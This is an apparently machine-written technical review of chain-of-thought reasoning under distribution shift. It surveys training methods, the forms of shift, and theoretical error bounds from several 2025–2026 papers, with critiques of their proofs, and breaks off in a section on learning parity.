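# Chain-of-thought reasoning under distribution shift: when step-by-step reasoning transfers and when it fails

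## Chain of thought and distribution shift: the basic ideas

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it may state the final answer at once (direct answering) or first write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). A trace is the text of those steps for one problem, without the final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that writing such steps improved the results of three large models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The improvement does not always survive a distribution shift, which is a difference between the test problems and the problems in the training data.

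### How a model comes to write steps

A model writes a trace the same way it writes any other text. It reads the text so far, adds one token to the end, and repeats this with the lengthened text until it produces a token that marks the end. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a series of functions, one for each length of text, that take the text so far and return the next token. This description assumes that the same text always yields the same token, whereas released models often pick at random among likely ones. Once the model has written "7 × 2 = 14", the 14 is part of its input, and later steps can use it without working it out again.

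The information available to the model when it produces its next step is the state. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, define it as a window of m tokens. Step i adds k new tokens, Δz_i, at the end of the window, and the k oldest tokens drop out:

z_i = z_{i−1}[k+1 : m] ⊕ Δz_i

where ⊕ joins two strings. Their theory requires every state to contain enough to settle the next step. To see how much this matters in practice, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to carry out chains of operations on strings of symbols. In one format each step of the trace restated the current string and the operations still to come, and in the other it left these out. On chains of seven operations, average accuracy was 85% with the full state and 68% without it.

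Models learn to write traces in three ways, and prompting takes the fewest resources. The user puts a few worked examples before the question, each with its own chain of thought and answer, and the model continues the pattern. With only eight examples, Wei and colleagues got PaLM 540B, a Google model, to reach the best score then known on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough without any examples. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so any skill in the trace must come from earlier training or from the prompt.

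In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on example outputs, which here include full reasoning traces. The idea is older than the name "chain of thought". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions "scratchpads", intermediate computations that researchers had already used in fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning also allows a clean comparison between step-by-step reasoning and direct answering. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), some models learn from logical statements followed by a proof and then a verdict of true or false, and others learn from the statements and verdicts alone.

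Such training uses teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each step from the correct earlier steps. At test time it has only the earlier steps it wrote itself. If it writes 7 × 6 = 48 in the middle of a calculation, it must continue from that mistake, although every training example continued from 42. A trace can therefore leave the training distribution even when the question came from inside it.

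Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without example traces. The model writes its own attempts, an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, for a method that puts a checking function where earlier methods had a learned model of human preferences. In the notation of *DéjàQ* (2026), training maximises

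E_{y ∼ π_θ(x)} [ r(x, y) − β D_KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x)) ]

Here x is the problem, y is the whole response of the model π_θ, and r is 1 if the check accepts the answer and 0 if not. The other term penalizes the model, with strength β, for moving far from a reference model π_ref. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case, in which the developers rewarded the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero equally for correct answers and for keeping to a required format. Nobody showed it what the steps should be, and its responses grew longer as training went on. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, they alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), so the traces of a single released model can have more than one origin.

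### The forms of distribution shift

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write distribution shift as p(x_tr, y_tr) ≠ p(x_tst, y_tst), where x is the input, y is the output, and the subscripts mark training and test. Each side is the product of p(x), how often an input occurs, and p(y | x), how likely each output is for that input. They call a change in p(x) alone covariate shift. A shift between sets of arithmetic problems is an example, since the rules of multiplication stay the same and only the questions differ. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and other data are called out-of-distribution.

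This definition covers changes as small as a stray comma and as large as a new branch of mathematics, so it helps to separate the forms. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this in a small artificial setting, using strings of letters and two main operations. The first, called "encode" here, moves each letter 13 places on in the alphabet, so that ABCD becomes NOPQ. The second, called "cycle" here, moves the first letter to the end, so that ABCD becomes BCDA. Each is an atomic step, meaning one elementary operation in a chain. The examples below use these operations.

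| Form of shift | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar operation | encode, then encode | cycle, then cycle |
| Novel composition | encode–encode, encode–cycle and cycle–encode | cycle, then cycle |
| Longer input | strings of four letters | strings of five letters |
| Longer chain | one or two operations | three operations |
| Changed wording or format | clean instructions | the same instructions with a stray token inserted |

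A novel composition combines atomic steps that each appeared in training, but never in that combination. Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to translate English to French and French to German and is then asked to translate English to German. In the table, the test problem is the same for an unfamiliar operation and a novel composition, and only the training data differ. Whether a problem contains new operations or only a new combination of them therefore depends on the model's training data and can't be determined from the problem alone.

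The forms also overlap. Success on inputs or chains longer than any in training is called length generalisation, but a longer chain is usually also a novel composition, and it has more steps at which the model can make a mistake. A low score on long chains is not enough to determine which of these caused the failure.

### A new problem made of familiar steps

Zhang and colleagues give an example that shows what CoT could achieve at its best. Suppose that the training data contain only products of two single digits, multiplications by 10, and additions. The test question is 7 × 26, a kind of problem that never occurred. The answer is still within reach:

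- 7 × 2 = 14
- 10 × 14 = 140
- 7 × 6 = 42
- 140 + 42 = 182

Every step is familiar, even though the problem as a whole is new. Answering directly would require the products of one-digit and two-digit numbers, which were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that the memory needed to multiply directly grows with the square of the number of digits, while with CoT it stays roughly constant.

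Zhang and colleagues' calculation is idealized, though. It uses an evaluator that never errs instead of a trained network, and it takes the way of splitting the problem as given, which leaves out much of the difficulty. If a model has seen only isolated sums and products, nothing in its training suggests splitting 26 into 20 and 6, or keeping 140 until 42 is ready. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a high-level plan, the intermediate information to use next, and the local operation to apply. For 7 × 26, only the local operations are familiar to the model. The plan has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from traces of other multi-step problems or from examples in the prompt. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reserves the term out-of-distribution reasoning for cases where both the problem and the decomposition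 it needs lie outside training. By that standard, 7 × 26 would not qualify for a model that had already learned to split products digit by digit.

If the question changes to 7 × 26 − 5, the model can reach 182 as before, but the last step, 182 − 5 = 177, needs subtraction, which was not in the training data. Writing more steps does not help unless one of them supplies the missing operation.

A step can also be only partly new. If training included only additions of numbers with at most two digits, 140 + 42 is unfamiliar even though the operation is familiar. The main result in Liang and colleagues' theory assumes that each step is in-distribution and only the combination is new. A shift in the steps themselves adds a separate term to the error.

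### Reusing steps or resembling traces

When a model gets 7 × 26 right, it may have combined general steps it learned, or it may have produced a reasoning trace that resembles those in its training data, with the numbers swapped. On familiar problems, the text would look the same either way. Problems that combine familiar steps in new ways help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that reuses steps should solve them, while a model that reproduces familiar traces should get worse as the problems become less similar to those traces. Testing an entirely new operation is less informative because both kinds of model should fail.

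Liang and colleagues attribute the benefit of CoT to reusing one single-step predictor along the chain, while Zhao and colleagues call CoT reasoning a "mirage" beyond the training distribution. Both views could be partly right. A model might reuse operations freely but copy its plans from training data, in which case its test results would depend largely on whether the test varied the operations or the plans.

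*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the responses of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones per model. The estimate approximates the effect of removing a document and retraining the model. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a reasoning question, even when it was present elsewhere in the 5 million. In three of four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one reasoning question strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a procedure, for instance code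 or a formula for the slope of a line.

This is good evidence that the models don't simply retrieve answers, but it is weaker evidence about distribution shift. The tasks were two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, which Ruis and colleagues chose because the models already solved at least 80% of such questions. The study shows a procedure carrying over to new numbers, but the same might not happen with a new kind of problem.

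### Correct answers, valid traces and faithful traces

Correctness depends only on the final answer. A trace is valid if every step is right and the steps lead to the answer. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A response can easily have some of these properties without the others.

In the earlier example of 7 × 26, a model could write 10 × 14 = 130 and 7 × 6 = 52, then add them to get 182. The answer is correct because the two errors cancel, but the trace is invalid. Another model could write four correct steps but recall 182 from memory without using them. Its trace is valid but unfaithful. A third might write 7 × 6 = 48 and actually use the 48 to reach 188. Its trace is faithful, but both the step and the answer are wrong.

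Zhao and colleagues produced such mismatches on purpose by training models only on encode-then-cycle and testing them on cycle-then-encode. Starting from ABCD, the intermediate string should be BCDA, but a model that follows the trained order writes NOPQ. Both orders end at OPQN. On this test, all the final answers were right but none of the traces were. When cycle-then-cycle was the combination missing from training, every trace was right but only 0.01% of the answers were. Zhao and colleagues take the correct answers with wrong traces as a sign of unfaithfulness, but that conclusion seems premature. The model may well have computed OPQN by the steps it wrote, in which case its trace was faithful even though those were not the steps requested.

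Researchers test faithfulness by corrupting or deleting steps and checking whether the answer changes. Zhao and colleagues cite such tests in which the answer often stayed the same.

Most evaluations in this field score only the answer. *Boule or Baguette?* mainly grades the true-or-false verdict and does not certify the proofs. The reward in RLVR has the same limitation, since a trace that reaches the correct answer by luck earns as much as a sound one. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used RLVR to train a model to find inputs for which a function returns a given output. They measured how often the model succeeded by running the function on its proposed inputs, but to learn how it searched, they needed a second language model to read and classify the traces.

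### Why shift is hard to measure in released models

Measuring a distribution shift requires access to both the training and the test data, but the developers of most released models keep the training data private. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that the test data differ from the training data. Their examples include BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, several of which are meant to measure generalisation in models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

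The size of pretraining sets makes it harder to tell whether a test problem is new to a model. Ruis and colleagues point out that sets of trillions of tokens often contain benchmark problems, and that rephrased copies can raise scores while escaping searches for matching word sequences. A high score on a seemingly new problem may therefore reflect a near copy in the training data. Problems that nobody had solved before avoid part of this difficulty, and *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* cites OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that reasoning models have some capacity beyond their training. If the claim holds, the model cannot have copied the finished solution, but outsiders still don't know how much the individual steps differed from anything in its training data.

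Researchers get around the secrecy by controlling at least part of the training. Zhao and colleagues train models from scratch on their letter strings, so they know every example. They also fine-tune existing models on the same artificial data, after first checking that the models' answers to it were random. Pang and Wang use 18 functions for training and hold back 6 others for testing. However, they start with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose pretraining data may cover problems that are absent from the fine-tuning data. Even if fine-tuning included no subtraction, for example, pretraining very probably included a great deal of it.

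## Bounds on error when test problems differ from training problems

An experiment shows how particular models did on particular problems, but a theorem applies to every model that meets its conditions. That includes models with secret training data, although someone still has to check the conditions. Three recent theorems give upper bounds on risk, which is a model's average loss over a distribution of problems, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. A low bound guarantees good average results, but a model can do well or badly under a high one.

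The upper bounds on error depend on different quantities. Zhao and colleagues use the distance between the training and test distributions, Liang and colleagues use the loss on single steps, and Zhang and colleagues use how much an early mistake disturbs later steps. All logarithms below are natural.

### The distance between training and test problems

Suppose that the loss of every answer lies between 0 and B. Let R_test be the risk on the test distribution, and let R̂_train be the average loss on the n training examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η over the choice of training examples, for any η between 0 and 1:

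R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B · TV + B √( log(1/η) / (2n) )

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no problems in common. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample. With B = 1, a training loss of 0.02, a distance of 0.1, 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the upper bound is 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.012, or about 0.23.

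The proof first bounds the average loss on the test distribution in terms of the average loss on the training distribution, using the fact that the average of a bounded loss can't change much between distributions that are close in total variation. It then bounds the average loss on the training distribution in terms of the loss on the actual training examples. Neither part depends on steps, traces or language, so the theorem applies equally to a model that answers directly or to an image classifier. If training and test share the same rule for writing traces, including the trace in the output doesn't change the total variation distance between them. The theorem therefore can't explain why CoT would transfer better or worse than direct answering.

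The factor of 2 is also unnecessary. Suppose that 90% of test problems come from the training distribution and 10% are of a kind that never occurred in it, so the TV distance is 0.1. With B = 1, a model that is perfect on the familiar problems and always wrong on the others has a risk of 0.1, but the distance term alone is 0.2. The factor comes from an inequality for quantities between −B and B, whereas the loss lies between 0 and B. Subtracting B/2 from the loss before applying the inequality reduces the term to B · TV. With B = 1, the published term, 2B · TV, reaches 1 at a distance of 1/2. Since no risk can exceed 1, the published bound is uninformative at that distance and beyond.

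Even the tighter version is uninformative about a novel composition. If cycle-then-cycle problems have probability 0 in training and 1 in the test, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. The distance is also 1 when a model trained only on elementary calculations is tested on 7 × 26, yet an evaluator that follows the right decomposition and gets each elementary calculation right has zero risk on that problem. Total variation depends on how much two distributions overlap, regardless of how similar their problems are. If training includes only four-letter strings, the distance is 1 whether the test uses five-letter strings or questions about Roman law.

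This is a problem for how Zhao and colleagues use the theorem. They call it a theoretical foundation for their view that the discrepancy between training and test data governs how well CoT works, and they rank their test conditions from novel compositions to entirely new operations. But all of those conditions are at distance 1 from the training data, so the theorem gives the same uninformative upper bound for each and can't explain any difference between them.

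They do propose finer measures for task, length and format, and treat the overall distance as an increasing function of the three. The measure for length is a function of the model's extra error at that length, which makes the explanation circular. The measure for tasks is more interesting, because it leads to a ceiling on success, and a proof of failure would need one. They add up the unfamiliar letters, operations and combinations in a problem, with a weight for each kind, to get a score S. They then derive that the probability of a fully correct chain is at most

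exp(−κ(S − τ))

where κ and τ are constants. But the derivation assumes that every unfamiliar element multiplies the probability of success by a fixed factor below 1. Exponential decay follows immediately from that assumption, and the theorem adds no independent reason to believe it. The constant τ is supposed to be a threshold beyond which performance collapses. The proof sets it to log(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the probability of success on familiar problems. Since π₀ is at most 1, this can't be positive, so the derivation contains no range of harmless novelty.

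The main theorem shows that if the distance between the training and test distributions is small, a model that does well on the training distribution can't do much worse on the test distribution. It doesn't support the other half of the view, that a large distance causes failure. That would require a lower bound on risk, which distance alone can't provide, because a model that is right about everything has zero risk at any distance. Evidence that a large distance causes failure therefore has to come from experiments.

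#### An error in the sampling term

The second part of the proof has a separate problem. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and B is likely to stray from its expected value. Zhao and colleagues apply the inequality to the trained model's losses on its own training examples. Training adjusted the model to make those losses low, so they aren't a fair sample of its losses in general.

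Suppose a model memorizes 10,000 products of twenty-digit numbers and answers 0 to everything else. Its training loss is 0. If the test problems come from the training distribution, the distance is also 0, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.012 on the risk (with B = 1 and η = 0.05), but the true risk is almost 1.

The inequality does hold for a model fixed before the examples were drawn. Replacing the training loss with the loss on fresh, held-out examples therefore repairs the theorem. Adding a term for the flexibility of the model class also repairs it. Neither change affects the distance term, so the weaknesses described above remain.

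### The loss on single steps

Liang and colleagues don't use a distance between whole problems. Their chains have T steps of k tokens each. Before step i, the model reads the state z_{i−1}, and the correct continuation is Δz_i. Let D_i be the distribution of the pairs (z_{i−1}, Δz_i) in correct solutions to the test problems, and let R_i be the model's average loss on D_i. R_final is the risk of the final answer when the model generates the whole chain itself.

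The loss on a token is −log max(p, ε), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The constant ε, which must be below 1/4, keeps the loss from exceeding B = log(1/ε). The loss on a step is the average over its k tokens. The theorem is

R_final ≤ (B k / log 2) · (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T)

The proof follows the chain up to the first mistake. The model always writes its most probable token, so its state is identical to the correct one until it makes a mistake. The first mistake must therefore happen in a correct state, and R_i is an average over only correct states.

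If the most probable token is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most 1/2, because the wrong one is at least as probable and the two can't add up to more than 1. The loss on that token is then at least log 2, and the loss on the step is at least (log 2)/k. A step with average loss R_i therefore goes wrong in at most a fraction k R_i / log 2 of cases. Any chain with a mistake has a final loss of at most B. Adding up the steps gives the theorem.

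If ε = 0.01 and each step is a single token, then B is log 100, or about 4.61, and the factor in front of the sum is about 6.64. Ten steps with a loss of 0.001 each add up to 0.01, so the final loss is at most about 0.066. By the same reasoning, at most 1.4% of the chains contain any mistake.

The factor k makes the ceiling much less useful for steps with many tokens. With 20 tokens per step and everything else unchanged, the ceiling rises to 1.3. At 35 steps it exceeds 4.61, the largest possible loss, so it no longer constrains the loss.

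The theorem also helps with the mismatch between teacher forcing and the test, where the model continues from its own steps. There is no mismatch before the first mistake, and Liang and colleagues extend this argument to the individual tokens inside a step. The teacher-forced losses therefore bound the free-running loss, with the same factor as before.

#### Which states training has to cover

If the step losses are small, the theorem guarantees a good final answer even when no complete solution of a test problem appeared in training. Liang and colleagues use this result to explain how CoT can handle novel compositions, but how much it explains depends on why the step losses are small.

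The state before step 1 is the question itself, so D_1 consists of the new questions, each with its correct first step. In the part of the theory where only the combination is new, the training examples for step 1 come from D_1. The model has therefore seen questions like these and their first steps, but never a complete solution to one. For 7 × 26, it would need training examples that start with such a product and have 7 × 2 = 14 as the first step, and isolated products and sums don't provide them.

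For cases like that, Liang and colleagues let the training examples for step i come from another distribution, Q_i, and add a discrepancy for each step to the sum of the losses:

disc(D_i, Q_i) = the largest value of |R_{D_i}(ψ) − R_{Q_i}(ψ)| over all models ψ in the class Ψ

Ψ contains all the models that training could produce, and the two risks are a model's average losses on D_i and Q_i. In the ten-step example, a discrepancy of 0.01 at each step would raise the upper bound from 0.066 to about 0.73.

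Unlike total variation, this discrepancy depends on the models as well as the data. Suppose training contains only single operations, and the test starts with the string ABCD and the instruction to cycle twice. No such state occurred in training, so the total variation distance at step 1 is 1. But if every model in Ψ can use only the current string and the next operation, the second cycle doesn't affect any model's output at this step, and the discrepancy is 0 as long as the strings have the same distribution in training and test. If Ψ also contains models that behave differently whenever two operations remain, one of them could be perfect in training and always wrong on the test, so the discrepancy could be as large as B.

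Large neural networks belong to the second kind of class, since they can represent almost any dependence on their input text. Their worst-case discrepancy will usually be large, regardless of how the trained model behaves. The bound doesn't establish whether training tends to produce models that ignore the irrelevant part of the state, and in practice transfer depends largely on this.

#### How many examples the guarantee needs

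The R_i are averages over whole distributions, which nobody can observe. Suppose that there are n independent examples for each of the T steps, and let R̂_i be the average loss on those for step i. When these examples come from the D_i, Liang and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − η,

R_final ≤ (B k / log 2) · [ R̂_1 + … + R̂_T + 2T · C + 3B √( 2T log(4/η) / n ) ]

C is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the models' losses. To compute it, one assigns each training example a random plus or minus sign and finds the model in Ψ whose losses best match the signs. C is the average of this best match over all assignments of signs. A flexible class has a high C because it can match almost any pattern of signs. Because of this term, the guarantee holds for every model in Ψ at once, including the trained one, so it avoids the error in Zhao and colleagues' proof.

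If the flexibility of the class is limited, both added terms grow like √(T/n). Analyzing each step separately would give T/√n. The first rate is better because all steps use one model, so their examples can be pooled into a single sample of size nT. For T = 25 steps and n = 10,000 examples per step, √(T/n) is 0.05 and T/√n is 0.25. If the total number of examples N = nT is fixed instead of n, longer chains leave fewer examples for each step, and √(T/n) becomes T/√N, which is again proportional to the number of steps.

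The constants are large. In the ten-step example with one token per step, 10,000 examples per step and η = 0.05, the last term alone adds 8.6 to the ceiling, although the largest possible loss is 4.61. Bringing that term below 4.61 takes about 35,000 examples per step, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 74 million. For transformers, the architecture of current language models, the complexity term also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The figure of 0.066 therefore applies only if the true step losses are known. The sampling terms are a guide to how error scales with T and n, but they are not useful for predicting the accuracy of a real model.

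The √(T/n) term is unavoidable in general. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which each step reads a bit and updates a running total that is either 0 or 1. The correct step flips the total whenever the bit is 1. The class contains only two models that both ignore the bit, one favouring keeping the total and the other favouring flipping it. One is slightly better because the bits are 1 slightly more or slightly less than half the time. If the margin is around 1/√(nT), the wrong model often fits even the pooled examples better, and choosing it increases the loss on the final answer by an amount proportional to √(T/n), provided T is at most n.

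Both models in this construction are wrong about half the time, so neither resembles a model that gets almost every step right. The result concerns how hard it is to choose between models on limited data. Choosing from a class that contains an almost perfect model may take fewer examples.

### How far a mistake spreads

In Liang and colleagues' proof, every mistake leads to the worst possible outcome. In practice, many mistakes have smaller effects. A rounding error in the second line of a calculation may hardly affect the result, or it may change a later decision and make the result useless. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure how much mistakes actually affect results.

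They separate the model's answers from the plan. An answer map f gives the model's answer to each question, and g gives the correct one. A chain rule produces the next question from the original question and all earlier questions and answers. The chain has K steps. Let q_g be the last question in the chain when g answers all the earlier ones, and q_f the last question when f does. Then

risk ≤ E[ ℓ(f(q_f), f(q_g)) ] + E[ ℓ(f(q_g), g(q_g)) ]

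where E is the average over test problems and ℓ(a, b) is the loss of answering a when b is right. This requires that the chain lead to the correct answer when g does all the work. It also requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, so that going from one answer to another by way of a third never costs less than going directly.

One part of the error is the oracle-trajectory risk, the model's loss on the final question when all the earlier answers are correct. The other is the trajectory-mismatch risk, the loss from reaching a different final question because an earlier answer was wrong. If the model writes 48 for 7 × 6 while working out 7 × 26, it has to add 140 and 48 instead of 140 and 42. A model that can add gets 188 instead of 182, so its oracle-trajectory loss is 0 and the whole error of 6 comes from trajectory mismatch.

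CoT can help under distribution shift through the oracle-trajectory risk, which depends on the original problems only through the final questions that correct chains produce. For example, products of one-digit and two-digit numbers may be absent from the training data, but their chains all end in additions. If training contained similar additions, the distance between the training questions and the final questions is small, even though the distance between the original problems is 1. Results on domain adaptation, the study of how models carry over from one distribution to another, bound this part of the risk by the sum of the training risk, a discrepancy between the training questions and the final questions, and a term that doesn't depend on the model. This is the same kind of bound as Zhao and colleagues' theorem, but it compares distributions that CoT can bring closer together.

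#### Why small errors are not enough

The mismatch part is harder to control. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can take any value, even if f is arbitrarily close to g on every question and the oracle-trajectory risk is 0. The only way to rule this out is to require the loss, the answer map and the chain rule all to be stable. A function is stable with constant c if changing its input changes its output by at most c times as much. If the function has several inputs, each has its own constant, and these constants add up to at most c.

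When a chain rule has a sharp threshold, a small error in an intermediate result can cause a large error in the final answer. Suppose a calculation continues one way if an intermediate result is at least 100 and another way otherwise. If the correct result is 100 and the model's is 99.99, the next question will be different, and the final answers can be as far apart as the problem allows. An abrupt jump in the answer map has the same effect, as does a loss that treats a tiny difference as a total failure.

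The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that chains without stability usually fail. Ordinary reasoning has many thresholds that cause no trouble because the intermediate results are far from them.

#### The amplification factor

When all three are stable, the mismatch has a ceiling:

trajectory-mismatch risk ≤ (λ φ δ / 2) · α_K(φ, δ) · d(f, g)

The constants λ, φ and δ belong to the loss, the answer map and each step of the chain rule. The distance d(f, g) is the largest gap between the model's answer and the correct one over all possible questions. α_K is the amplification factor. If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, it is

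α_K(φ, δ) = (1 − (φδ)^{K−1}) / (1 − φδ), or K − 1 when φδ = 1

This is the sum 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … with K − 1 terms. To see where it comes from, suppose δ = 1 and errors are measured in units of d(f, g). Each new answer contains the error in its question, multiplied by φ, plus up to one unit of new error. With φ = 2, the error in the questions can grow from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on, reaching 511 after nine updates. With φ = 0.5, the sequence starts 1, 1.5, 1.75 and stays below 2.

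The table also gives the full upper bound on the mismatch when answers are numbers, the loss is the absolute difference (λ = 2), and the model is never off by more than 0.01 on any question.

| φ (with δ = 1) | α for 10 steps | Ceiling for 10 steps | α for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.09 | 19 |
| 2 | 511 | 10.2 | 524,287 |

Depending on φδ, the ceiling levels off, rises linearly or grows exponentially. The exception is when the answer map dampens errors (φ below 1) but the chain rule enlarges them (δ above 1). The ceiling can then grow rapidly even if φδ is below 1. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the geometric sum for ten steps would be 3.7, but the actual factor is about 30, and for 20 steps it is over 1,700. This happens because the chain rule can build a new question directly from an earlier one, so the error passes along without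 going through the answer map, which would have dampened it.

Zhang and colleagues also construct cases where the error equals the upper bound, so no tighter bound can be derived from these constants alone. In these cases, the model is off by the same amount and in the same direction on every intermediate question, whereas errors that partly cancelled would produce a smaller total error.

The distance d(f, g) limits what the theorem can show about distribution shift. It covers every possible question, including those that no chain ever reaches, so one bad answer anywhere raises it. A low average loss on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a small distance. If answers can only match or not match, a single wrong answer makes d(f, g) equal to 1. The theorem is most useful where answers can be nearly right, as in numerical work.

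### Do errors have to compound exponentially?

A popular argument holds that a model that writes enough reasoning steps will almost certainly reach a wrong answer. If each step goes wrong with probability p, a chain of T steps is free of mistakes with probability (1 − p)^T, which shrinks exponentially as T grows.

Liang and colleagues construct a task to show that their bound, a sum over steps, can't be improved in general. Each step fails independently with probability p, and a failure permanently changes the state. The final answer is therefore wrong if any step fails, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T over T steps. For p = 0.001, that is 1% after 10 steps, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

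The probability of failure in a chain of T steps is at most T times the per-step error rate p, so it grows at most linearly with the chain's length, not exponentially. The chance of success does shrink exponentially, falling to one half after about 0.69/p steps, which is 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 for a rate of 0.1%. Reducing the per-step error rate tenfold therefore makes chains about ten times as long feasible. The argument limits chain length for a given error rate, but it doesn't show that the error rate must stay fixed.

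It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the amplification factor φ is below 1, so that each step passes on only part of the error it receives, the final error can stay bounded however long the chain is. A chain with φ = 0.5 and δ = 1 may contain a small error in every line and still finish within a fixed distance of the right answer. The chance of a perfect chain is then zero, which matters a great deal if the answer must be exact, as with a whole number or a proof, but hardly matters if an approximate answer will do.

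With φ = 2, however, errors grow exponentially in size. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' upper bound, which is linear in the number of steps when the step losses are equal. They cap the loss at B, so a mistake can't get worse, and they count how often mistakes begin. Zhang and colleagues measure how large errors become and set no general cap.

The remaining assumption is that the model never corrects a mistake. If a correct state becomes wrong with probability p at each step, and a wrong state becomes correct with probability r, the share of wrong states settles at p/(p + r) over a long chain. Even a modest ability to notice and correct mistakes therefore prevents accuracy from declining exponentially toward zero. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.2, just under 5% of states are wrong, whether the chain has 100 steps or 10,000. Without correction, 63% of chains would be wrong after 100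 steps.

This value of r is only an illustration, and there is reason to doubt that it would hold under distribution shift. A model trained only on correct traces has never seen a wrong state followed by a repair, so every mistake takes it outside the training distribution, where p and r may both be far from their usual values. Reinforcement learning is different because the model also trains on attempts that contain mistakes.

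The theorems don't account for this kind of repair. Liang and colleagues' ceiling still holds for a model that corrects itself, but it counts every chain with a mistake as a failure. Zhang and colleagues' chain rule could include a question that checks earlier answers, but the check would help only as far as it reduced the stability constants. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2026) obtains a risk bound that isn't exponential in length by modelling each step as a noisy move towards a solution. This approach assumes correction from the start, and the paper doesn't consider distribution shift.

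So errors in step-by-step reasoning can compound exponentially, but only when steps amplify earlier errors, or when any mistake makes the task fail and can't be corrected later.

### Conditions behind the proofs

Zhao and colleagues' theorem makes no assumptions about reasoning steps, so it applies widely but explains little about CoT. The other two rely on considerably more assumptions.

Both analyses assume deterministic decoding, although released models often sample their tokens at random. Liang and colleagues' theorem seems easy to extend to sampling. If a model gives the correct token probability p, it samples a wrong one with probability 1 − p, which is never more than −log p, so the argument that counts first mistakes needs little change. Zhang and colleagues expect sampling to complicate their proofs without changing their overall conclusions, though they haven't worked it out.

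The assumption that the decomposition is known is more serious. Zhang and colleagues take the plan as given and say that they don't model cases in which a system has to learn the plan and the answers together. They also fix the number of steps and consider only problems that the chain rule can solve when every answer is right. In Liang and colleagues' setting, the model writes the plan itself as part of its steps, but each test problem has one correct chain, and the losses R_i compare the model with that chain. A model that computes 7 × 26 as 7 × 25 + 7 gets the right answer but still has a high loss at the first step. Neither theorem covers how a model finds a workable decomposition for a new kind of problem.

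Both theories also require the state to contain enough information to determine the next step. Zhang and colleagues meet this requirement by using the chain rule to condition each step on the original question and everything after it. Liang and colleagues allow old tokens to drop out of the window, so they have to assume that the remaining tokens lose no essential information. If they do lose some, two equally common problems can look identical to the model even though the next token should differ. The model can then do no better than assign each token a probability of 1/2, for a loss of log 2. That one ambiguous token is enough to raise the upper bound to B, the largest possible loss, even if the model is perfect at every other step.

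## Proofs about which training data produce steps that transfer

The bounds in the previous section start from a trained model and its errors. They don't explain how training produces steps that transfer, or which data it needs. Nobody can follow the training of a large language model mathematically, but researchers can do so for very small models on simple tasks, and can then prove that training succeeds or that it fails.

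### Learning parity with and without steps

In the k-parity problem, the input is a list of d bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The same k bits are relevant for every input, but the learner has to find out from examples which ones they are. If d = 6 and bits 1, 3, 4 and 6 are relevant, the input (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) has the answer (−1) × 1 × (−1) × (−1) = −1.

The task splits into products of two numbers, arranged as a binary tree. In the example, bits 1 and 3 multiply to −1, bits 4 and 6 multiply to 1, and these two results multiply to −1. When k is a power of 2, the lowest level of the tree has k/2 products, the next has k/4, and so on up to the answer. The tree has k − 1 steps in total, and a trace lists their results in order.

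Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyzed whether gradient descent can learn this task. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly computes the gradient, which gives each parameter's effect on the loss, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

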